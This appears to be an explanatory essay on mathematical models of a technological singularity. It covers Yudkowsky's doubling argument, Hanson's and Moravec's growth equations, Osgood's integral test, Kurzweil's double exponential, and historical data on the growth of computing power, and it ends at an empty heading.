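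Companies now spend far more on AI chips than $10 billion a year, a thousand times the budget in the essay. At $10 billion, R would be 100 and the community would become infinite about six months after the start, so a start in 2025 would put the infinity point no later than mid-2026. If only a tenth of the money went on artificial researchers, the wait would be 19 months. The true value of R is uncertain because many of the chips serve ordinary customers and the human community is much larger than 10,000. Even so, these figures are evidence against treating every brain-sized computer as a computer scientist as soon as it is cheap enough. In 2025 such machines could do only part of the job, and the people who design and manufacture chips still had to do the rest at human speed.

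## 1996 to 2008: the argument that each doubling takes half as long

In Solomonoff's model, the number of machine researchers grew but their speed stayed the same. In the 1990s, writers on the singularity considered machine researchers that also get faster. This assumption led to the simplest and most quoted hyperbolic model, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before.

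Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had the general idea but gave no equation. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium in March 1993, he argued that animals often adapt slowly because natural selection tests inventions in the world, while people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. He thought computers that run such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as radical as the one from animals to people. He saw no reason why superhuman intelligences would not create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and expected the first superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

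Doubling times also shrink in double exponential growth, yet the quantity stays finite at every date. A model can therefore predict a blow-up date only if it specifies how quickly doubling times shrink.

### Two subjective years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave such a rule in an online essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*. He announced it on 18 November in *Sites* (1996), a message to the Extropians email list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. The essay opens by rewording Moore's law in three steps: computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, and finally "every two subjective years of work". The blogger Laurel Papworth quotes this opening in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005).

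A subjective year is the amount of thinking that a person does in a year. For human researchers, subjective and calendar years are the same. A machine running at twice human speed gets through two subjective years in one calendar year. If machines as fast as people take over the research, they need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast and need one year for the second, six months for the third, and so on:

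2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Chalmers extends the argument to intelligence by supposing that each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, as well as twice as fast. Infinitely many generations still fit into four years, so intelligence also passes every finite level in that time, even though the gains in intelligence do not shorten the intervals between generations.

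Yudkowsky dated the process to 2021 by extrapolating computing speed until it matched an estimate of the brain's processing power. Chalmers takes this as the predicted date of the singularity, but the wording could also mean the year in which computers match the brain, with the infinity following up to four years later. A longer passage from the essay, which Hanson quoted in 1998, puts human-equivalent computers at around 2035. The 14-year gap is seven doublings, or a factor of 128 in computing speed, which is small compared with the disagreement over the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and, Chalmers notes, no longer endorsed the date or the argument from hardware trends.

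The longer passage also compares how much of the world's thinking is done by humans and by computers. While computers are weak, human brains do almost all of it. Yudkowsky expected the human share to be vanishingly small ten years after computers reached human equivalence. Ordinary two-year doublings would be enough for that. If machines started with the same total capacity as humanity, they would have 32 times as much after ten years, or 97% of the total.

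An equation can include both groups from the beginning. Let m be the capacity of all machines divided by that of all humans, and let the percentage growth rate of m be proportional to the combined total, 1 + m:

dm/dt = (ln 2 / 2) m (1 + m)

While m is tiny, it doubles every two years, as in Moore's law. If m starts at 0.001, it reaches 1 after 17.9 years and infinity after 19.9 years. Without feedback, it would reach 1 after 19.9 years. So m becomes infinite at almost the same time as a simple extrapolation of Moore's law would bring machines level with humanity. In this version, it therefore makes little difference which of the two events the 2021 date describes.

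### Variants of the series

The four-year total depends on details that the essay leaves open. In the stepwise series, the machines complete a whole doubling before they move to faster hardware. If they upgrade continuously instead, their speed s, measured relative to a human researcher, follows

ds/dt = (ln 2 / 2) s²

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, and the solution is s = 1/(1 − (ln 2 / 2) t), which becomes infinite after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. Each doubling still takes half as long as the last, but the first takes only 1.44 years because the researchers speed up while working on it. If they upgraded their hardware less often, only after each tenfold improvement, s would take 7.4 years to become infinite.

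The number of machine researchers could also double each time their speed does. Research labour then quadruples with each doubling of speed, so each period is a quarter as long as the one before, and the total is 2 + 1/2 + 1/8 + … ≈ 2.7 years. This version assumes that total computing power quadruples each period, because doubling it allows either twice as many researchers or the same number running twice as fast, but not both. It could quadruple if, for instance, factories made twice as many chips and each chip were twice as fast.

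The table compares the variants, all starting when machines can do as much research as people.

| Version | First three doublings (years) | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Speed doubles, upgrade after each doubling | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Speed doubles, continuous upgrades | 1.44, 0.72, 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Speed and number double, upgrade after each doubling | 2, 0.5, 0.125 | 2.7 |
| Speed and number double, continuous upgrades | 1.08, 0.27, 0.07 | 1.4 |
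| Machines and humans work together, continuous upgrades | 0.83, 0.53, 0.30 | 2.0 |

All five totals are between one and four years, so the choice of variant matters far less than two assumptions that all the variants share: each doubling takes the same amount of work, and twice the research labour does that work in half the time.

### The exchange of September 1998

Hanson questioned these assumptions on the Extropians list, in a message titled *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*. He called Yudkowsky's passage the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He took it to mean that hardware improves at a rate proportional to the computing power devoted to research, but couldn't tell whose computing power counted.

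If all of humanity counts, along with its computers, the model conflicts with history. The world's population had tripled since 1930, which should have cut the doubling time to a third but had not. For most of history, the population grew while computing hardware did not improve. Hanson also asked why the model left out animal brains.

If only hardware research counts, the doubling time should have shortened as the industry hired more researchers. Hanson believed it had not shortened over the previous half-century, though he had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. Economists have since measured the growth in research effort, and their results support him. Hanson also doubted that a large team of computer researchers in 1700 could have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers in 1999 would have halved the doubling time.

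Hanson's evidence concerns the number of researchers, whereas the halving series depends on their speed. Many research steps must be done in order, and a faster researcher finishes all of them sooner, but adding researchers cannot speed up all of them. The historical record is therefore more direct evidence against the variants that add researchers. But it also weakens the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. The industry achieved its steady two-year doublings with a growing workforce, so a team of fixed size would have needed more than two years for the later ones. If each doubling took twice as much work as the one before, machines that doubled in speed each time would take the same time for every doubling.

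Damien Sullivan (1998) replied that engineers were already in such a loop. They used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and Sullivan doubted that they could have built current chips without the previous ones, at least within two years. He also thought it misleading to compare the world's total computing power with its total brainpower, because people use most of theirs on seeing, understanding speech and dealing with office politics. Sullivan expected machines to take over more of the work, but saw no reason for growth to become explosive rather than exponential.

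Yudkowsky (1998) answered that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that the scenario was implausible as it stood, because nothing justified extending the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as people. But he considered it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed. He called it a "least-case argument", meant to show that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone.

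That is true, but it doesn't establish hyperbolic growth, because the rate of progress also depends on past progress when growth is merely exponential.

Hanson (1998) responded that this was by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's pages, and that the objections suggested it was much too optimistic in other respects. He said that anyone using it as a lower bound on future growth would have to defend it against those objections. He was right about this, because a scenario that leaves out some sources of speed is a lower bound only if the sources it includes work as described. Yudkowsky offered no other calculation in the thread, and described his longer *Singularity Analysis* (1998) as "a series of educated guesses".

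### What faster growth would require of investors

Three months before this exchange, Hanson had published *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), an analysis of what would make the whole economy grow as fast as computing. He estimated that consumption per person had doubled about every 35 years and scientific progress every 15, compared with every two years for computing power.

His model has three main relations. Savers demand a return r that equals their discount rate d, about 3% a year, plus the growth rate g of consumption per person, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now:

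r = d + g

Investors receive only a share i of the total return A on the worst project that anyone funds. The rest goes to others, such as firms that copy an invention:

r = iA

Finally, total growth, including population growth n, equals the fraction s of capital used to make more capital, multiplied by the return on it:

g + n = sA

Combining the three gives

A = (d − n)/(i − s)

For 1995 Hanson took n = 1.4% and assumed i = 50%, which gives savings of 34% and a return of 10% a year. As s approaches i, the denominator approaches zero and A can rise without limit. The economy therefore has a slow mode, in which people's impatience keeps returns low, and a fast mode, in which returns can rise with technology. For the economy to double every two years, as computing power does, savings would only have to rise from 34% to about 48%, but the return on the worst project would have to rise from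 10% to about 73% a year.

This last condition is hard to meet, because a technology that makes some projects extremely profitable may not affect growth at all. Investors race to be first and start each project as soon as it promises a competitive return, which uses up the extra profit. Growth speeds up only if even the worst project improves greatly, and that requires a technology that makes almost every kind of capital more productive.

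Bottlenecks make this harder still. Hanson argued that free electricity would have only a minor effect in the short term, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Cheaper computers likewise did not reduce the cost of training people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them. Hanson concluded that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy into the fast mode quickly, although all new technologies together might do so in about a century and a half.

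Under this analysis, a runaway loop could still occur within the computer industry, but it would not necessarily spread to the rest of the economy. The analysis is less convincing for machines that can do any human job. By Hanson's own figures, human skills earn about two-thirds of all income, so these machines would come closer than any earlier technology to improving every project at once.

### Yudkowsky's test for strong feedback

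Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), partly to answer the point that engineers already use computers. He compared these engineers to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. Annual income rises once, to $100,500, so total earnings still grow linearly. They grow exponentially only if the investor keeps reinvesting the interest.

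To distinguish the two cases, Yudkowsky proposed adding to the accumulated stock from outside and seeing how much the growth rate changes. He imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 receiving computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but learn nothing from the design. He guessed that the doubling time would fall from eighteen months to about seventeen, and that with computers from 1998 it might rise to nineteen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at a small cost relative to its income. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem, and neither he nor the commenter had data from a chip company.

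The guess implies a growth exponent, p, of about 1.01. At one doubling every eighteen months, computers from ten years in the future would be about 100 times as fast but would speed up progress by only 6%, so the percentage growth rate would rise as computing speed to the power 0.012. This is strictly hyperbolic growth, but the blow-up date would be some 175 years away.

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were uploads, software copies of human brains running on the chips they design. Let R be the function that converts research time into computer speed. Under Moore's law, in suitable units, speed is R(t) = e^t. The historical record cannot show whether t is calendar time or the subjective time of the researchers, because human brains have always run at the same speed. If subjective time is what matters, and y is the total that has passed for the uploads, then y increases at the current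 speed of the computers:

dy/dt = R(y) = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. Computer speed is then e^y = 1/(C − t), the same hyperbola as in the continuous version of the 1996 argument. If speed doubles every eighteen subjective months, it reaches infinity after 2.2 years. In this world, supplying chips from six doublings ahead would multiply the calendar rate of progress by 64.

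The function R can take other shapes. Chip speeds that would grow linearly under human engineers would grow exponentially under uploads, and growth as the square of time would become hyperbolic. R can also be flat for a while, as when Yudkowsky supposed that Moore's law would stall from 2020 to 2030 under human engineers. For uploads, the stall would last ten subjective years, so its calendar length would depend on how fast they were running when it began. Uploads that started at human speed in 2008 and doubled their speed every eighteen subjective months would be 256 times as fast as people by then, and the stall would last two weeks. A stall at the beginning would last the full ten calendar years, and a permanent limit would stop progress however fast the uploads ran.

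Yudkowsky did not consider the scenario remotely realistic. It assumes that the rest of the economy, including customers and investors, also runs on the chips, and that robots give the uploads hands and senses that speed up at the same rate. If sensors and manipulators are the bottleneck, R has to describe their progress instead. Any step that takes a fixed amount of calendar time, however fast the researchers think, would also keep computing speed from reaching infinity. Hanson objected in the comments that the model was extremely stark and left out the usual elements of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky's main reservation was that it covered only faster minds, which he distinguished from better ones. He argued that a chimpanzee could not do in 100 years what a person does in 95, even though the two species share 95% of their genetic material.

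### Inside and outside a speed explosion

In his response to Chalmers, Hutter separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and compares what participants and ordinary human observers might experience. Under Yudkowsky's equation, their experiences could differ greatly. Chips keep doubling in speed every eighteen months by the uploads' own clocks, so the uploads see ordinary exponential growth. The main change they notice is that the planets move more slowly across the sky. They never reach an infinity, because infinitely many subjective years pass before the blow-up date.

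Outside observers see most of the progress at the end. With a doubling time of two subjective years and continuous upgrades, the machines' first ten subjective years of work take about 2.8 calendar years. The next ten take a month, and the twenty after that take a day. Human supervisors who reviewed the work weekly would therefore miss decades of it.

The machines would have to wait for any outside process that had not sped up with them. After ten doublings they would think 1,024 times as fast as people, so a chemical test that takes one day would seem to them to last almost three years. By then, only about one calendar day would remain before the equation reached infinity, and a single test would use up nearly all of it.

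## 1999 to 2003: how strong the feedback must be

In February 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec began weakening the feedback between computing power and research in his model to see when the blow-up would disappear. It persisted with weaker feedback than he had expected.

### Knowledge and computing power

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, separates two quantities. W is the world's knowledge and V is computing power. Each addition to W multiplies V by a fixed factor, so in suitable units

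V = e^W

The reasoning is that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. A better algorithm might get the same result with half the computation, a better processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a better circuit technology might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make a computer eight times as powerful.

The outcome then depends on who produces the knowledge.

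| Researchers | Equation | Computing power | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | dW/dt = 1 | V = e^t | never |
| Computers alone | dW/dt = V | V = −1/t (t below 0) | t = 0 |
| Both | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1) (t below 0) | t = 0 |

The first case is Moore's law, with a fixed number of people working at a steady pace. In the second case, V grows at the rate V × dW/dt = V², which gives the same hyperbola as the continuous version of Yudkowsky's argument. Moravec measures time so that V becomes infinite at t = 0.

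The third case, which he thought the most realistic, gives dV/dt = V(1 + V), the equation from the previous section in which human and machine capacity add together.

Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing stock of it may take more and more computation. He tried the weaker relations V = e^√W and V = e^(W^(1/4)), but W still became infinite in a finite time. If computers do all the research and W starts at 0, W becomes infinite after 1 time unit under the original relation, 2 under the square root and 24 under the fourth root. Growth became exponential only when he reduced the relation to V = W. If people also contribute, dW/dt = 1 + W, which gives W = e^t − 1.

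### Two linear effects that multiply

The blow-up returned in a case that looks almost as tame. Suppose that the power of each computer is proportional to knowledge, and that the number of computers is proportional to knowledge too. Total computing power is the product of the two, so V = W², and

dW/dt = 1 + W²

The solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. If either the number of computers or the power of each one were fixed, growth would only be exponential. When both grow, doubling the world's knowledge produces twice as many computers that are each twice as powerful. New knowledge then arrives about four times as fast, so the next doubling takes about half as long.

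| Time | Exponential case, V = W | Blow-up case, V = W² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 1.72 | 1.56 |
| 1.3 | 2.67 | 3.60 |
| 1.5 | 3.48 | 14.1 |
| 1.57 | 3.81 | 1,256 |

The explosive case accumulates less knowledge than the exponential one for the first 71% of the time to blow-up, because W² is smaller than W while W is below 1. Anyone comparing the two over only that period would wrongly conclude that the exponential case is faster.

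Obsolescence does not necessarily prevent the blow-up. NYU's *Blow-up* (2026), notes for a differential equations course, includes a question about which starting values lead to infinity when x changes at the rate x² − x and when it changes at the rate x² + 1. The first rate would describe computers working alone while knowledge goes out of date at a rate proportional to W. In that case, W reaches infinity only if it starts above 1, and falls toward zero if it starts below 1. At the second rate, every starting value leads to infinity. If people keep adding knowledge at a steady rate while some of it goes out of date, the equation is dW/dt = 1 − W + W². The right side never falls below 0.75, so W still reaches infinity, after 2.4 time units instead of the 1.57 it takes without obsolescence.

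### Any exponent above 1

Somewhere between V = W and V = W², growth changed from exponential to explosive, and in 1999 Moravec could not solve the equations in that region. He found a simpler way in October 2003. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaces W and V with a single quantity x and writes the growth exponent as (n + 1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

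Starting from x = 1, the solution is

x = (n/(n − t))^n

which becomes infinite at t = n. As n increases, p falls towards 1 and the blow-up moves further away. It disappears only in the limit, where the formula turns into e^t.

With n = 100, p is 1.01. The table compares this curve with a plain exponential that starts at the same level and with the same growth rate.

| Time | Exponential | p = 1.01 | Ratio |
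|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 38,000 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 4.9 × 10^9 | 10 |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2.4 × 10^8 |
| 90 | 1.2 × 10^39 | 10^100 | 8 × 10^60 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | infinite | – |

If computing power initially doubles every two years, t = 10 is about 29 years after the start. By then it has grown more than 20,000-fold on both curves, and the doubling time on the explosive curve has shrunk only from 24 months to about 21.6. Only the explosive curve ever becomes infinite, 289 years after the start. But someone who did not know the initial growth rate could fit a plain exponential, growing about 5% faster than that rate, to the curve's first 29 years with errors of no more than about 7%. Measurements of computer performance are rarely precise enough to detect errors that small.

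### The integral test

A general rule covers all these cases. Suppose that x grows at a rate f(x) that is always positive. Climbing a small distance dx then takes a time of dx/f(x), and adding up these times from the starting level x₀ to infinity gives the total:

T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, x becomes infinite after a time equal to the integral's value; otherwise it stays finite at every date. Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, trace the rule to an 1898 paper by W. F. Osgood.

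The test shows that f(x) can grow faster than x without causing a blow-up, as with f(x) = x ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. The integral of 1/(x ln x) is ln(ln x), which rises slowly but has no upper limit, so x never reaches infinity. For f(x) = x (ln x)², the integral is −1/ln x, which approaches zero as x grows, so x reaches infinity in a finite time, 1/ln x₀.

Doubling times make the difference easier to see. Starting from x = 2, the nth doubling under x ln x takes about 1/n of a time unit, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit even though its terms approach zero. Under x (ln x)², the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n² of a time unit, and those times add up to a finite total.

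| Doublings completed | Time under x ln x | Time under x (ln x)² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.441 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.443 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 1.443 |

Moravec found the same boundary by solving equations one at a time. He used 1 + ln x instead of ln x so that growth could start at x = 1. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) gives the double exponential e^(e^t − 1), while squaring the bracket gives e^(t/(1 − t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Substituting y = ln x turns the first equation into dy/dt = 1 + y and the second into dy/dt = (1 + y)², so the logarithm of x grows exponentially in the first case and hyperbolically in the second. The question about x is therefore the original question applied to its logarithm.

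Repeating the substitution shows that multiplying x(1 + ln x) by 1 + ln(1 + ln x) gives a triple exponential, which is still finite at every date. Raising that last factor to any power above 1 makes the solution blow up again. Moravec kept adding layers of logarithms and wondered about the limit of this process, "a function still barely faster than linear" yet only infinitesimally short of a blow-up.

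The test depends on how f behaves at levels no computer will reach. About 270 doublings would multiply x by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the two columns of the table differ most beyond that point. A function that is eventually larger can also take longer to drive x to infinity. For example, x^1.01 exceeds x(1 + ln x)² only once x passes about 10^630, so growth from x = 1 takes 100 times as long to reach infinity under x^1.01.

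### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected growth to be faster than exponential, but without becoming infinite in finite time. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he described the singularity as a nearly vertical phase in which "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". He thought his historical charts of computing already showed double exponential growth, and he offered a model to explain it.

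In the model, computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge, W, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. That gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the amount spent on computing, which rises exponentially by itself. With N = e^(at) and V = W,

dW/dt = c e^(at) W

where a is the growth rate of spending and c is a constant. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

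which is a double exponential. The formula printed in 2001 raises a constant to the power t twice over, which simplifies to the form e^(Ct²). That curve accelerates too, but far less. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the double exponential form.

Kurzweil made spending depend only on the date, whereas in Moravec's explosive case, V = W², the number of computers depends on knowledge. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues prove an extended version of the integral test for growth rates that are a function of time multiplied by a function of x, f(x). As before, x can become infinite at a finite time only if the integral of dx/f(x) is finite. In Kurzweil's equation f(W) is W, so the integral is infinite. No spending schedule fixed in advance could therefore make W infinite at a finite date, however steeply spending rose.

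Sandberg sees no clear reason to keep spending separate from knowledge, because greater knowledge would presumably enlarge the economy that pays for computers. He argues that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would produce a blow-up. This claim is slightly too strong, since spending proportional to 1 + ln W would produce only another double exponential, but spending proportional to W^0.01 would be enough for a blow-up. Buyers do spend more on computers as computers become more useful, so Sandberg's objection is serious. Kurzweil's model avoids infinity mainly because it omits this feedback.

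Kurzweil's other assumption, that V is proportional to W, also makes the feedback weaker than his own account of invention implies. He called the assumption conservative because innovations generally multiply one another's effects. Moravec wrote V = e^W for the same reason, and with that equation V reaches infinity in a finite time even if spending is constant.

### The correspondence of 2003

Vinge's 1993 essay had prompted the equations, and he discussed them with Kurzweil and Moravec in an exchange published as *Singularity math trialogue*. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify in theory a growth rate equal to knowledge raised to a power above 1. He proposed a growth rate of k(1 + log k) instead, where k is knowledge.

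He based this on the value of networks. If the internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. The total value of a network with n users is then proportional to n log n, so a network that grows from a thousand users to a million becomes 2,000 times as valuable. Kurzweil thought a rival rule from Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, overstated the increase. That rule makes value proportional to n², so the same network would become a million times as valuable.

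The analogy supplies a possible mechanism, but it does not show that research follows the same law as the value of a network. Ord independently found a similar form plausible if researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. He also thought this form would hold only under narrow conditions, since duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily make growth slower.

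Kurzweil also argued that exponential gains in computing often yield only linear gains in knowledge. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found this pattern in five fields. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 more in Go. It improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree and predictions of protein structure by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. In oil exploration the effect varied between companies. At BP, each tenfold increase raised the share of successful wells by 43 percentage points, while the depletion of easier wells lowered it by 14 points a year.

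Chess shows how this can happen. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. But Elo is itself a logarithmic scale, as Ord points out, which weakens the chess evidence. A gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Measured in odds, the performance of chess programs grows as computing power to the power 0.6, which is a power law rather than a logarithmic relation. The weather result does not have this problem, because degrees are not a logarithmic unit. The models need a measure of knowledge of how to build better computers, which none of the five fields provides.

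Even if Kurzweil was right about linear gains, a blow-up could still follow. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, according to which the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows with the logarithm of the total investment in research. Let I be all the computing used for research so far, and suppose that W = r ln I. If knowledge improves computers in the way Moravec first assumed, with V = e^W, then V = I^r. When computers do all the research, I increases at the rate V, so

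dI/dt = I^r

Here r is the returns to research, the number of times computing power doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth is exponential at r = 1 and hyperbolic above it. Each tenfold increase in research adds the same amount of knowledge, but computing power can still reach infinity in finite time if that knowledge improves computers enough. Kurzweil's formula follows from a different reading, in which the rate of discovery, rather than total knowledge, depends on the logarithm of computing power. Combining dW/dt = 1 + ln V with V = e^W gives dV/dt = V(1 + ln V).

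Kurzweil's last argument was that a finite world could not hold infinite knowledge. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* concedes that dW/dt = W² leads to infinity, but rejects the equation because matter and energy appear to be finite. Some growth theorists whom Sandberg discusses also rule out exponents below 1, because these imply that knowledge began from zero at a finite date in the past. That leaves only p = 1. Sandberg replies that a simplified model need not hold for all time. The finite-world argument also counts against Kurzweil's own curve, the double exponential e^(e^t − 1), which passes 10^100 at t = 5.4 and would eventually exceed any physical limit.

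Moravec answered that past data could not determine the exponent. His n = 100 curve supports him, and Ord has since generalized the point. Whether growth blows up depends on f(x) at all levels up to infinity, so without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out a blow-up. This weakens Kurzweil's appeal to historical trends, but it also leaves Moravec without evidence for an exponent above 1.

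Moravec also replied that Vinge had never meant an actual infinity. Vinge's own statements are consistent with this. In Blaschke's interview *Vernor Vinge* (2003), he still defined the singularity by the creation of superhuman minds. In notes for a talk to computing professionals, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he wrote that the hardware side of this scenario needed exponential growth to continue only "long enough to create our post-human successors".

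The exponent may hardly affect the date of an event of that kind. Suppose that such beings require computers 1,000 times as powerful as today's, and that computing power now doubles every two years. A plain exponential reaches that level in 19.9 years, and Moravec's curve with p = 1.01 reaches it in 19.3.

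## The record of computing growth from 1890 to 2026

Every hyperbolic model requires doubling times to keep shrinking as computers improve. Past data can show whether this has happened, but they cannot prove that a curve will reach infinity. The usual tool is a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage increases. Exponential growth forms a straight line on this chart, while hyperbolic and double exponential growth both curve upwards.

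Doubling times help to tell the two apart. For a growth exponent p and a current growth rate g, the time left before blow-up is 1/((p − 1)g) and the doubling time D is 0.69/g, so

D = 0.69 (p − 1)(t* − t)

where t* is the blow-up date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time therefore falls along a straight line that reaches zero at t*. In double exponential growth it shrinks by a constant percentage each year and never reaches zero.

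### Kurzweil's 49 machines

For his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 in constant dollars would buy with each of 49 well-known calculators and computers. The chart starts with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census and continues through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil preferred this measure to the number of transistors per chip because it also reflects improvements in design, such as processors that work on several instructions at once. Moravec drew similar charts in the 1990s and also thought doubling times were getting shorter.

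Kurzweil expected a straight line on the logarithmic scale but found an upward curve. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

These figures look surprisingly hyperbolic. The three doubling times fall almost exactly on a straight line when placed at the middle of their periods (1930, 1958 and 1983), and the line reaches zero in 2010. The implied growth exponent is about 1.05. But Kurzweil dates the one-year doubling time vaguely, and elsewhere in the essay he assigns it to the 1990s. Moving the last point to 1995 postpones the blow-up date by 16 years, to 2026.

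Kurzweil fitted a double exponential instead:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Doubling time from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | 10.5 months |
| 2045 | 8 months |

On this curve, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. Kurzweil estimated that power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2023, $1,000 spent on Nvidia's H100 bought roughly 3 × 10^13 calculations per second. The forecast was too high by a factor of about 600, even counting the H100's low-precision operations, which are close to the brain-like calculations Kurzweil had in mind. At the recent doubling time for AI chips, 1.7 years, closing the gap would take about 16 years.

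Kurzweil also observed that it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per $1,000, while by 2001 the industry was adding that much every day. This is not evidence of a rising growth rate, because the amount added per day keeps increasing under any exponential growth, however slow.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. This date, his best known, does not come from a blow-up either. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds it unclear why a disruptive event should happen at that particular multiple, and why the advances Kurzweil predicted for the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. Growth is so fast by then that the choice of multiple has a fairly small effect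 on the date. At the pace of the 2001 formula, lowering the multiple from a billion to a million would bring the date forward by only about seven years.

Kurzweil (2006) explained in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that his singularity metaphor referred to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity.

### The break in the 1940s

The economist William Nordhaus built a longer series based on computers' performance rather than their components. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard of comparison. It also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

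In an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) estimated that computing had improved 1 to 5 trillion times since 1900, or 30–35% a year. He thought efficiency had risen perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, or one doubling every 30 years. Nearly all the improvement must therefore have come after about 1940, which implies a doubling every 1.5 to 1.7 years from then until 2002.

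Kurzweil's doubling time of three years from 1910 to 1950 amounts to an improvement of about 10,000-fold. If mechanical calculators improved slowly and electronic computers then arrived in the 1940s, most of that improvement could have come in the last ten years. The three-year figure would then be an average of slow and rapid improvement, and would not describe the growth rate in either period.

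Growth may have been exponential both before and after such a break, at a faster rate afterwards, as in Hanson's account of the world economy. A smooth curve drawn through the break would still bend upwards on a logarithmic chart, and could be extrapolated to a date at which computing power becomes infinite. The replacement of moving parts by electronics is a simple explanation for the break, and it requires no feedback from computing power to research.

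The strongest statistical evidence for acceleration comes from *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), which examined six historical series on data storage, communication bandwidth and the speed of computation. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. The paper rejected plain exponential growth in all six, which is good evidence against a constant growth rate from the telegraph era to the present. As with the evidence above, however, a single break in the trend could also produce this result.

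A mixture of technologies could also produce acceleration. Suppose that 99% of the world's computing power doubles every three years and the other 1%, a new type of machine, doubles every year. At first the total doubles about every 2.9 years. The new machines overtake the old ones after ten years, and after twenty the total doubles about once a year. This is as large an acceleration as Kurzweil found over the twentieth century, although both technologies grow at constant rates and neither helps to improve the other.

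Individual technologies often improve at a constant exponential rate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* calls exponential trends in technological development surprisingly common. The evidence for hyperbolic growth would be much stronger if doubling times had kept shrinking within one technology, measured the same way throughout.

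### Tuomi's criticism and Kurzweil's reply

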